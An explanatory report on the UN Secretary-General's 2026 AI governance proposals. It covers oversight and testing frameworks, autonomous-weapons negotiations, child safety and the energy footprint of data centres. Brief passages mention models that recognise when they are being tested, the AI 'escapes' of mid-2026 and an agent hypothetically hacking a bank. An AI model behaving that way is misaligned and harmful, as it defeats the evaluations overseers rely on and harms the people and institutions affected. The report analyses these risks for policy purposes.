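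UN News listed six elements. Most of them already exist somewhere, though seldom for every country:

| Element | Closest existing piece | What governments would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | The EU's code of practice and company frameworks | Which protections every frontier model needs |
| Common approaches to testing | The safety institutes' joint exercises | Methods, and who gets access to unreleased models |
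| Safeguards and standards | ITU and ISO/IEC standards | Detail on dangerous capabilities |
| Basic transparency | Reports that companies publish in California or file in the EU | What to publish and what to share in confidence |
| Independent evaluation and oversight | The European Commission's powers | Who would oversee companies elsewhere, and with what authority |
| Support for every country | The Network of Centres and the proposed Global Fund for AI | Who pays |

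Independent oversight is the most ambitious of the six. Guterres does not seem to have specified whether he wants a new UN body, a group of national regulators or private auditors approved by governments. A UN inspectorate would need a treaty and the consent of the countries where the developers are based, while governments could approve private auditors under their existing laws.

EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres used his opening speech to ask for comparable evaluations, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, while allowing countries to take their own approaches. He mentioned that the Network of Centres had grown to 27 members, and he also wanted stronger national capacity to test systems in local conditions. The Scientific Panel's brief on capacity-building supports this by recommending that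 countries test AI in their own languages.

In January, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) made a similar proposal. It suggested that the Dialogue produce a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework" with shared risk categories and rules on what companies must disclose. The Scientific Panel would develop the framework with regulators, which would be hard to reconcile with its duty not to prescribe policy. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the safety discussions in Geneva, thought that much of the planning had already happened. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) wrote that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks is "already in our hands".

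The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, a non-binding appeal mainly for investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua reported that participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries to share. A Finnish minister said the summit had heeded a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" from Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. French president Emmanuel Macron promoted a separate text, the Paris Call. These overlapping appeals show wide interest, but they also let governments choose a document to sign instead of negotiating a framework.

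### Is aviation a good model?

Guterres has repeatedly compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, industries he says earned trust because governments held the makers accountable. Aviation is the most useful comparison because aircraft, like AI models, are built in a few countries and used in nearly every country.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 members, sets minimum safety standards, while the aviation authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies the aircraft. Other countries' authorities accept that certificate or make further checks. A government that departs from a standard has to notify the agency, whose auditors examine how well each country supervises safety. Countries follow a common procedure for investigating accidents, which is meant to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. This system lets a poor country use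 safe aircraft even if it can't test a jet engine itself.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of death fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engineering, training and navigation account for much of the improvement, but shared standards and accident reports also helped spread good practice.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how the same system can fail. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, and other countries relied on the American certificate. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and the EU a day later, both before the United States. European officials then carried out their own review before letting it fly again. Mutual recognition of AI safety tests would also save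 a great deal of work, but its reliability would depend on the first tester. If a company mostly tests itself and every government accepts the result, they will all accept its mistakes too.

The comparison with aircraft also has limits. Engineers understand well the physics that determines how an aircraft behaves, and its design changes slowly. Nobody can yet work out from an AI model's parameters what it will do, and a user can change its abilities overnight by giving it new tools. Regulators also cannot recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it, the way they can ground an aircraft. Testing before release is therefore more important for AI than for aircraft, but also less reliable.

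### Secrecy, weak science and slow negotiations

Companies and governments have good reasons to keep some test details secret. A published question about weapons may help someone build one, and developers can train a model on published questions so that it scores well without being safer. American and Chinese officials are also unlikely to let the other side examine their best unreleased models. Institutes could still produce comparable reports by agreeing on methods, keeping the most sensitive questions private and exchanging only the results. They could also check one another's work on an open-weight model that everyone already has. Outsiders would still have to take some results on trust, which is scarcest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

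A more serious objection is that the science of safety testing is too weak to standardise. If governments fix a test now, companies may optimise for it, and some models can already recognise when they are being tested. A bad international standard could be worse than none, because ministers would mistake a pass for proof of safety. This is a strong argument against a worldwide pass mark, but a much weaker one against common reporting, which would help researchers discover which tests predict real behaviour. Governments could require testers to publish their margins of error and review the methods every few months, though a UN process that meets once a year is too slow to do those reviews itself.

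Treaties take even longer. The EU took more than five years to get from the first draft of its AI Act in April 2021 to full powers over frontier developers, even though its 27 members already shared a parliament and a court. The Global Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and AFP described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

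Nuclear safety offers a more encouraging precedent, though a narrow one. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. They took until 1994 to adopt a broader convention on the safety of nuclear power plants, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports. Governments can evidently agree quickly to exchange warnings after a bad accident, but they are much more reluctant to give up control over their own industries.

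Incident reporting is therefore the part of Guterres's framework that governments could most plausibly finish within a year. At Bridgetown he asked for more openness about "near misses" as well as serious incidents, and the escapes of mid-2026 gave every government a reason to want it. A first agreement could define what counts as an incident, set a deadline for warning other countries, and name an office in each country to receive the warning. Governments could agree to this without settling which models are too dangerous. The agreement would still depend on companies promptly telling their own governments, and a company that fears lawsuits or lost customers may stay quiet.

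### Could small countries afford it?

Most countries cannot fully test a frontier model. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million in 2023, or roughly $125 million. That is more than five times what each developing country would get if Guterres's proposed $3 billion fund were divided equally among them. Testing also requires specialists in weapons and computer security, whom small states can rarely hire.

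Local testing takes much less work. Writing 2,000 questions in a local language and checking the answers would take about 500 hours at 15 minutes per question, or three months' work for one person, plus time to repeat the checks when the model changes. Small countries could leave the tests for weapons and cyberattacks to larger institutes and concentrate on language, local law and the public services in which they plan to use AI. A regional centre could do this for several countries at once. These countries would need access to the larger institutes' results, so the framework's transparency and support matter more to them than the right to run every test themselves.

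Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants contractual power as well. An interviewer asked her whether a frontier company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, allAfrica reported, and argued that the right to cut off the models should be a condition of the sale. Such a clause would work for a service that a ministry rents, as long as the ministry can do its job without it. It would not stop an agent that attacks from a data centre abroad, where Barbados has neither a contract nor jurisdiction. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, also has little leverage over a company with hundreds of millions of users, so Caribbean governments would probably get better terms by negotiating one standard contract together.

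## What limits did he ask for on weapons and on children's use of AI?

In Shanghai, Guterres asked for two firm limits: that people stay in charge of all life-and-death decisions, and that children not be given an AI system until someone has proven it safe. By December 2026, neither was a binding global rule. Governments had missed his deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Several had begun to restrict chatbots for children, but mostly without requiring proof of safety.

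### What does "anchored in international law" mean?

Guterres also wanted AI governance "anchored in international law". Most of that law predates modern AI and does not mention it, but it applies to a state's use of AI just as it applies to the conduct of its police and soldiers.

Human rights law covers how governments treat people under their authority. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects life, privacy, fair trials and equal treatment. Police who use AI to pick out suspects must still avoid arbitrary arrests and discrimination. Governments must also protect people from abuse by companies, usually by passing and enforcing laws. The United States has ratified the Covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it. Every UN member except the United States, including China, has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes a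 child's best interests a primary consideration.

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, bind states and organised armed groups. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Most states have also accepted a duty to review whether new weapons are legal. A commander who orders an unlawful attack cannot escape these duties by blaming the software.

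Treaties are agreements between states, so they bind companies only through states. Applicants rejected by a bank's AI system because of their ethnicity, for example, have to sue under national law. Under the UN's 2011 guiding principles, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not binding. International criminal law can apply to individuals, including an executive who knowingly helps to commit a war crime, but the International Criminal Court cannot try a company. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first treaty on the subject, lets each state that joins decide how to deal with private companies, and it does not cover national defence.

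### What is an autonomous weapon, and what is human control?

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, according to the UN definition in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). This includes a drone that searches an area for tanks and strikes any it recognises, but not one that a soldier steers to its target by video. On a broad reading, it also includes the automatic guns that some warships have used for decades against incoming missiles. The breadth of the definition is one reason many supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

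Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, asked for bans on weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and on weapons that deliberately target people. An ICRC expert objected that the second kind turns a human life into "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". An automatic gun that only shoots down missiles could remain legal.

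Governments disagree most about what counts as human control. Suppose a commander sends twenty drones into a valley to destroy any tank they find in the next hour. She has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target, but nobody approves each strike. If refugees are sheltering beside a tank, no human weighs the danger to them. Some governments would say she controlled the attack, and others that she gave up control when she launched the drones.

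The ICRC asks for "meaningful human control". American military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander might satisfy by deciding carefully when to launch. Negotiators in Geneva tried to combine the two in the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. Both sides could accept that phrase because it leaves open how much control each situation needs.

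In September 2025, Guterres told the Security Council that humans must retain "authority over life-and-death decisions", as Klare (2025) reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. His wording in Shanghai, "control over every life-and-death decision", is stronger, because a general can have authority over a whole battle while controlling very few of the shots.

Taken literally, his request also covers AI that only recommends targets. In 2024 the magazine +972 quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system suggested in Gaza. The Israeli military denied letting a machine choose targets. If the account is right, a human made every decision but had little control over any of them. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not address this.

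Armies want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, and because some attacks come too fast for a human to respond. Defenders of these weapons add that machines do not panic or take revenge. Critics reply that software can fail in unexpected ways and repeat the same mistake across thousands of weapons. Investigators may also struggle to find anyone to blame if the commander did not foresee the error and the programmer did not know where the army would use the weapon.

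Russia and the United States have argued that existing law is sufficient, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). They have a point, since it is already illegal to use a weapon in a town if it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. But existing law leaves each army to judge, usually in secret, whether its own weapon meets that standard. Governments have added specific rules before, as in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons even though the laws of war already prohibited unnecessary suffering.

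### Did governments meet the 2026 target?

In October 2023, Guterres and the ICRC's president called on states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, a much easier target, but governments missed both.

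Most of the talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The group worked from a text that its Dutch chair revised after each round. In September 2025, 42 countries called this text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

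On 5 September 2026, the experts agreed on a text. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards treaty talks. The ICRC (2026) had said of a draft in August that it fulfilled the group's mandate but that a treaty would need several more critical elements. The final version was weaker than treaty supporters had wanted.

The full membership then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference, held once every five years. In a video message on the first day, Guterres asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to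 negotiating one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, opponents had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday night, the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates saw a text that still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, both phrases were gone, including the words Guterres had used on Monday.

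The members finally agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and to decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The experts will now draft the instrument itself, rather than elements of one. This is a small step, because Russia, the United States or any other member can still block the result in 2028, though Jurist reported that the Swiss president of the conference called it a "significant step forward".

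Support is much broader in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and asked the experts to finish their work with a view to future negotiations. Its disarmament committee had approved the draft a month earlier by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a further vote, apparently held by the committee in autumn 2026.

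Supporters could use that majority to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as Løvold recommends. The Arms Trade Treaty is a good precedent, since the General Assembly adopted it by a vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia or the United States would not bind the countries whose weapons cause most concern, though it could discourage other armies from buying them. Members might also leave, as several European countries recently left the treaty banning landmines because they fear Russia.

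A treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but an army could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one with a software update. Governments could require weapons to record who approved each attack, which would help investigators but would not prevent an army from secretly updating the software.

### What did Guterres tell the Security Council?

Three days after the Geneva conference ended, Guterres spoke at a Security Council debate on conflict resolution and new technology. He said that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), and again asked governments to start treaty negotiations urgently. Russia and the United States can each veto Council resolutions, so the Council could not force negotiations either.

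According to Xinhua's summary, he described three dangers from unregulated AI. The first was its use in war. He said that algorithms reportedly shape more and more decisions about whom to attack, and that armed groups as well as states can obtain them. He warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi" for avoiding accountability. The second was false information. He said that AI makes it cheaper to spread, and that parties who cannot agree on what is real "cannot agree on peace". The third was an uncontrolled race between companies and between rival powers, in which demand for minerals, energy and water is already causing tension.

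Guterres called linking AI to the command and control of nuclear weapons "a recipe for catastrophe" and said that only humans should decide whether to use them. Several nuclear powers have accepted that humans should control this decision. Britain, France and the United States promised this in 2022, and Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed it in November 2024. Nuclear powers are less willing to let other countries set the rules. In 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, and the United Nations listed France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among the opponents.

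### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe for a child?

No test can prove that a chatbot will never harm a child. Suppose 3,000 children use one in a trial and none comes to serious harm. Researchers could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk was below about 1 in 1,000, because at that level of risk a trial of this size would still find no serious harm about 5 per cent of the time ((1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 50 million children then used the chatbot, almost 50,000 could still be seriously harmed.

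Medicines regulators face the same problem. They approve a drug without proof of perfect safety if trials show that its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular illness, dose and age group, and they keep collecting reports of side effects. Under a similar standard, a company might have to show that its AI mathematics tutor helps 12-year-olds learn and rarely gives them dangerous advice. Approval would not cover using the same model as a companion for a lonely teenager.

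Toy rules rely more on known hazards, so manufacturers check for small parts, toxic chemicals and flammable materials. American law also requires an independent laboratory to test toys for children aged 12 and under. An ordinary toy stays much the same after testing, but a company can change a chatbot overnight, and the chatbot's answers depend on what the child types. In 2025 PIRG, an American consumer group, found that an AI teddy bear would discuss sexual topics and tell users where to find knives.

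Long conversations are especially hard to test. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. Tests of single questions would not detect this problem. Testers would need to simulate weeks of conversations, including some with distressed children, before trying the system with families who had agreed to take part.

Many children already use these products. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 64 per cent of American teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. In a Common Sense Media survey that year, 72 per cent of teenagers had tried an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner.

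The evidence of harm is serious but does not show how common the harm is. The Scientific Panel's report mentioned deaths linked to chatbots, and several American families have sued chatbot companies after a child's suicide. Lawsuits can reveal what a chatbot told a child but not how many other children are at risk. In surveys, loneliness could look like an effect of chatbot use because lonely children may turn to chatbots more often.

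Guterres's rule would also fail to protect children who don't use AI themselves. UNICEF reported in February 2026 that, in a study across 11 countries, at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Protecting them requires limits on what adults can do with image generators.

If applied strictly, the rule could deprive children of useful tools, such as the tutoring system in the Turkish experiment that the Panel cited. It would also require companies to identify children, which could mean checking every user's age and collecting sensitive data about adults. A strict rule makes most sense for AI companions and products designed for children. General chatbots need age-appropriate protections and close monitoring, because many children will find a way to use them.

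### What have governments done to protect children?

California came close to Guterres's demand in 2025, when its legislature passed a bill on companion chatbots. The bill would have kept children from using any that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would amount to a ban for minors. He signed a milder law, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, take steps to keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be minors, and remind those minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

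Australian rules that took effect in March 2026 require age checks before AI companions can provide sexual or other harmful content. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a child's age to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. China's internet regulator proposed rules in December 2025 that would require a guardian's consent before a minor could use a chatbot for emotional companionship. All of these measures put duties on companies, but they mostly target particular harms and do not require companies to prove overall safety first.

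The G7 governments also made political commitments on child safety in 2026. These bind companies only if the governments put them into law. The Child Safety Pledge that Guterres announced in Geneva is even weaker, because companies can decline to join.

| Limit | What states have accepted | What remains a request |
|---|---|---|
| Law on AI in war | The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons | A treaty specific to these weapons |
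| Human control over force | Two more years of drafting, with no promise of a binding result | Bans on unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | Political statements by Britain, China, France and the United States | A binding rule for all nuclear powers |
| Children's safety | General duties under the Convention on the Rights of the Child, except in the United States, and some national laws on chatbots | Proof of safety before a child uses any AI system |

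## Can AI run on renewable power by 2030, and will companies disclose its footprint?

By 2030, AI companies could probably buy as much renewable electricity as they use in a year, and several of the largest say they already do. Running on renewable power around the clock is much harder, and many American developers are turning to gas. Companies disclose more than they used to, but they still choose most of what they publish, and their figures are hard to compare.

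### What Guterres asked for and how companies answered

In Shanghai, Guterres asked companies for disclosure and for renewable power by 2030. He asked governments to include "clean power" in their energy plans. Clean power usually includes nuclear energy, while renewable power does not, so a company that ran entirely on nuclear reactors could fit a government's clean-power plan and still miss his 2030 target.

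Guterres set the 2030 target in New York on 22 July 2025, as Insurance Journal's *AI Should Run on 100% Renewable Energy by 2030, UN Chief Says* (2025) reported. On 23 June 2026, he launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative in London. It is meant to make companies' impacts public and comparable, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). Joining is voluntary, as E&E News' *UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels* reported.

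No major company appears to have adopted the 2030 target in reply. Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, came closest to supporting Guterres on disclosure. She said in an interview before the UN announcement that all companies building data centres should disclose their footprints, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). She also wanted "one holistic interoperable standard". Yet Amazon discloses the least of the four largest cloud and social media companies, according to a ranking by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao.

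Some companies had already made energy pledges. OneStop ESG mentions Google's goal of using carbon-free energy around the clock by 2030 and a similar Microsoft pledge for the same year. Both pledges allow nuclear power. Google, Amazon and Meta have also reported buying enough renewable power to match their annual electricity use, Google since 2017. If Guterres's target is read loosely enough to count annual matching, these three companies had already met it when he set it.

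### How much electricity, water and land?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. The 2025 figure is about 1.7 per cent of world consumption, which was 28,600 TWh according to Changemakr Asia. The IEA expects the share to be about 3 per cent in 2030.

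The totals include data centres that mainly handle email, video or bank records, although news reports often attribute all the electricity use to AI. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, shows electricity use tripling by 2030 in AI-focused data centres and growing by 40 per cent in conventional ones. Combined with the two totals, those growth rates imply that AI-focused centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, roughly a third of all data-centre electricity and 0.6 per cent of the world's. By 2030 they would use slightly more than half of the data-centre total. The split is approximate because the growth rates are rounded and conventional centres also run some AI.

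Forecasts of data centres' electricity use vary widely. The IEA's 2025 scenarios for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 TWh. For China alone, Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* gives 400 to 600 TWh in 2030, while the head of China's energy regulator expects 800 TWh, according to chinapolicy's *the AI+ energy action plan*. If China used 800 TWh of the IEA's global forecast of 950 TWh, the rest of the world would have 150 TWh, less than American data centres used in 2023. Either one of these forecasts is badly wrong or Chinese officials count facilities that the IEA leaves out.

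They may well count differently, because estimates of recent use also disagree. The IEA put Chinese data centres' electricity use at 100 TWh in 2024, according to Eco-Business' *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. The Chinese regulator's figure for 2025 was 170 TWh, according to The Star's *AI integration plan for China energy sector* (2026).

Falling energy use per task makes forecasting even harder. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year. But an AI agent or video generator can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a text chatbot, so total use can rise even as each task needs less.

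Guterres said that in 2030 only five countries might use more electricity than data centres, and that the water data centres use could meet the basic needs of sub-Saharan Africa's 1.3 billion people for a year, according to Reuters' *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs* (2026). The electricity comparison is about right, since only China, the United States, India, Russia and Japan use more than the roughly 950 TWh that data centres might use in 2030.

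The water comparison is much harder to support. In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centres would consume about 1,200 billion litres in 2030, including the water used to generate their electricity. Divided among 1.3 billion people, that is about 2.5 litres per person a day, enough for drinking but not for cooking and washing too. At 20 litres per person a day, a common minimum, the region would need about 9,500 billion litres a year. Guterres may have used a wider definition of water use, perhaps including evaporation from hydropower reservoirs, but readers can't interpret the comparison without knowing the definition.

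Land use depends mainly on the source of electricity. Supplying 950 TWh from solar farms would take around 9,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Cyprus, assuming two hectares per megawatt and panels that average a quarter of their maximum output. Gas plants need far less land. A company could therefore report a smaller land footprint by choosing gas over solar, which is a good reason to publish land, carbon and water figures together.

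The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 per cent of the global electricity sector's emissions. Local effects can be much larger than the world averages suggest. American developers are building 21 large AI data centres, and according to Kauf, 19 of them are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, which may have to share its grid and water supply with them.

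### What belongs in a full footprint?

At the Geneva Dialogue, the UN Environment Programme's chief digital officer listed sources of AI's environmental footprint: critical minerals, manufacturing, water, electricity, electronic waste, and the extra use that follows when AI becomes cheap and convenient. Her remarks appear in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *AI opportunities and implications*. She also complained that the session's official title left out the environment, although UN members had adopted a resolution on AI's environmental sustainability in December 2025.

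AI's footprint begins with mines and chip factories, which need large amounts of energy and very pure water. Developers then train a model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months. Each answer uses a little more energy, and for a popular model the total can exceed the energy used in training. The chips also need cooling. Evaporating water removes heat with relatively little electricity, while systems that save water often need more power, so a company can improve one figure while worsening the other. After several years, operators replace the chips, and the old ones have to be reused, recycled or dumped.

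Companies disclose part of their environmental footprint in annual reports. Axios found that new reports from Google, Amazon and Microsoft showed emissions and water use still rising. Microsoft had begun publishing water and power figures for individual sites. Amazon reported the best water efficiency but not its total electricity consumption. Google published no company-wide figure for water efficiency, arguing that a global average hides local risks.

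Only Meta disclosed the water used to generate its electricity. De Vries-Gao calculated that this was about 24 times the amount used at its data centres. Peter Gleick, a water researcher, thought it was "probably not totally fair" to hold technology companies accountable for water that power stations use. But he called the question legitimate and said asking it would encourage a switch to renewable sources that need little water. If companies reported the two amounts separately, readers could decide whether to count both.

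These reports still do not answer Guterres's request for the footprint of AI *systems*, because they cover whole companies. When an AI developer rents computers, the electricity may appear in the cloud provider's accounts, mixed with that of other customers. Two developers have published figures for individual answers, both in mid-2025:

| | Google's Gemini | Mistral's Large 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What it measured | The median text prompt, of undisclosed length | An answer of 400 tokens, or word fragments |
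| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 0.03 grams | 1.14 grams |
| Water | 0.26 millilitres | 45 millilitres |
| Main difference in method | Counts only water used at the data centre, and lowers the carbon figure for clean power purchases | Counts water across the life cycle, including electricity generation and hardware |

Mistral, a French company, reported about 170 times as much water per answer as Google, but these figures don't show which company is more efficient. Much of the gap may come from what each company counted, because Google's figure excludes the water used to generate its electricity. If Google's electricity needed as much water relative to its sites as Meta's did, its figure would rise to about 6.5 millilitres, and the gap would shrink to a factor of seven. Differences in answer length and model size could explain some of the rest.

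A single company's estimate also depends on what it counts. Google estimated that a median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity when it included idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling, but 0.10 when it counted only the active AI chips. Neither figure includes training, and customers can infer very little from either about the electricity used by an agent that works for hours.

Companies have commercial reasons not to disclose more, because rivals could use a model's electricity consumption to estimate its computing budget and running costs. Boris Gamazaychikov, who advises companies on AI's environmental impact, told Axios that he did not expect regulation soon but thought pressure from business customers would make companies more open. Unlike Guterres, a large customer can make disclosure a condition of a contract. Customer pressure will probably produce more figures for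 companies and data centres than for individual models, unless regulators require both.

### Renewable power on paper and hour by hour

Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 megawatts (MW). It uses 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over the 8,760 hours of a year, and the company that owns it signs a contract to buy the same amount from a solar farm. Under yearly matching, the company can say it runs on 100 per cent renewable power.

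If the farm gets sun for 10 hours in every 24, it has to produce an average of 240 MW during those hours to reach the yearly total. The data centre uses 100 MW of that and other customers use the remaining 140. Without storage, the data centre takes its 100 MW from other sources on the grid, perhaps coal or gas, for the other 14 hours. That adds up to 511 GWh a year, so the solar farm matches at most 10/24, or about 42 per cent, of the data centre's use hour by hour.

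Batteries can close much of this gap. The data centre would need about 1,400 megawatt-hours of storage to get through the night, plus some extra for losses. At an assumed $125 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost around $175 million, which is small compared with the several billion dollars an AI data centre of this size can cost. Batteries for one night would not last through a cloudy week, so the company would also need wind, hydropower or geothermal energy, a much larger solar farm, or a grid connection to other renewable suppliers.

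Yearly matching still has value because the midday surplus can replace fossil power elsewhere, and a long contract can help a developer finance a solar farm that would not otherwise exist. Technology companies signed 40 per cent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to Development Docket's *IEA* (2026). Buying a certificate from an old hydropower dam does much less, because the dam would have produced the same electricity anyway. Google matched all its electricity with renewables over 2024, but its own hourly accounts show that only 66 per cent was carbon-free when matched hour by hour, even with nuclear included.

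Data centres as a whole are much further behind. They get about 27 per cent of their electricity from renewables, compared with about 30 per cent from coal, 26 per cent from gas and 15 per cent from nuclear, according to IEA figures cited in *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy* (St. John, 2026). In 2025 the IEA expected renewables to supply about half of the growth in data-centre demand to 2030, which would raise the renewable share to only about 38 per cent.

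Running data centres entirely on renewables by 2030 would take about 820 TWh of additional renewable electricity a year. That is achievable, since it is a little less than the growth in the world's renewable generation in 2024. But homes, factories and electric cars need new renewable power too. If data centres outbid them for it, AI would look cleaner and the world's emissions would barely change. Guterres's target would do more for the climate if it specified electricity from new renewable sources on the same grid, generated in the same hour that data centres use it. In October 2025, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which publishes the emissions accounting rules most large companies follow, proposed requiring this hourly matching.

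### Does China require cleaner data centres every year?

Guterres was broadly right that China requires data centres to use more renewable power each year. A July 2024 plan set a goal of raising their use of it "by 10 percent annually", according to Xinhua's *China sets green targets for data centers* (2024). That could mean 10 per cent or 10 percentage points, so a data centre that gets 30 per cent of its power from renewables would have to reach either 33 or 40 per cent the next year.

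China has also set a target of 80 per cent renewable power for data centres, but sources disagree about its scope and date. chinapolicy writes that new data centres in the national computing hubs must already meet it, up from 50 per cent in 2021. Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 432* (2025) gives 2030 as the date for data centres in the hubs. Argus Media's *China mandates renewable power use for industry* (2025) reports an 80 per cent target for data centres in rules covering 2025 and 2026.

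Operators use green certificates to prove compliance, and these have been the only official evidence since 2025, according to Uptime Institute. A data centre can therefore comply on paper while using coal power at night. Coal still generates most of China's electricity (Patel, 2026, *China Briefing 25 June 2026*). The government wants non-fossil sources, including nuclear, to produce half by 2030. Even if it succeeds, the average grid mix will be far from Guterres's goal.

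China does not appear to publish how many data centres comply. Carbon Brief mentions a 2024 update in which more than 50 had met a "green" energy standard, but this does not show how the rest performed. Renewable power also costs extra, and chinapolicy reports that data centres are reluctant to pay for it. Enforcement may improve. Patel reported that, from August 2026, the government planned to set binding targets for companies' use of low-carbon power and other clean energy, with quarterly monitoring of provinces and major industries.

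Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is a favourable place to run AI on renewable power. The operator of a computing base there trains AI at midday, when solar output peaks, and backs up data at night, when the wind is strong. Even so, the base's own wind and solar station, which has storage, covers only about 40 per cent of the electricity the base was designed to use. The operator buys more renewable power on the market and uses the public grid as a last resort. It can delay training for a few hours, but a company answering users' questions has to respond promptly even when there is little wind.

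China is also the clearest example of what Guterres asked governments to do. MLex's *China's five-year energy plan backs AI integration, green power for data centers* (2026) reports that the country's new five-year energy plan coordinates computing hubs with large renewable energy bases. Digital Watch's *China outlines AI and energy integration plan* describes a separate AI and energy plan with 29 tasks.

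Such planning is useful because a Chinese computing centre takes about eight months to build, but its substation takes three to five years. Planners can also overestimate demand. An engineer quoted by chinapolicy found that data centres in north-western China used only 30 per cent of their planned power by their fifth year. A poor country that built power lines for underused data centres would lose money it could have spent connecting homes.

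### Reporting in Europe, gas and nuclear in the United States

Axios reported that no law requires companies to detail many of AI's environmental effects. EU energy efficiency rules do require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, waste heat and share of renewables every year. The public mostly sees totals for countries or the EU, so local residents cannot necessarily look up the figures for a nearby data centre.

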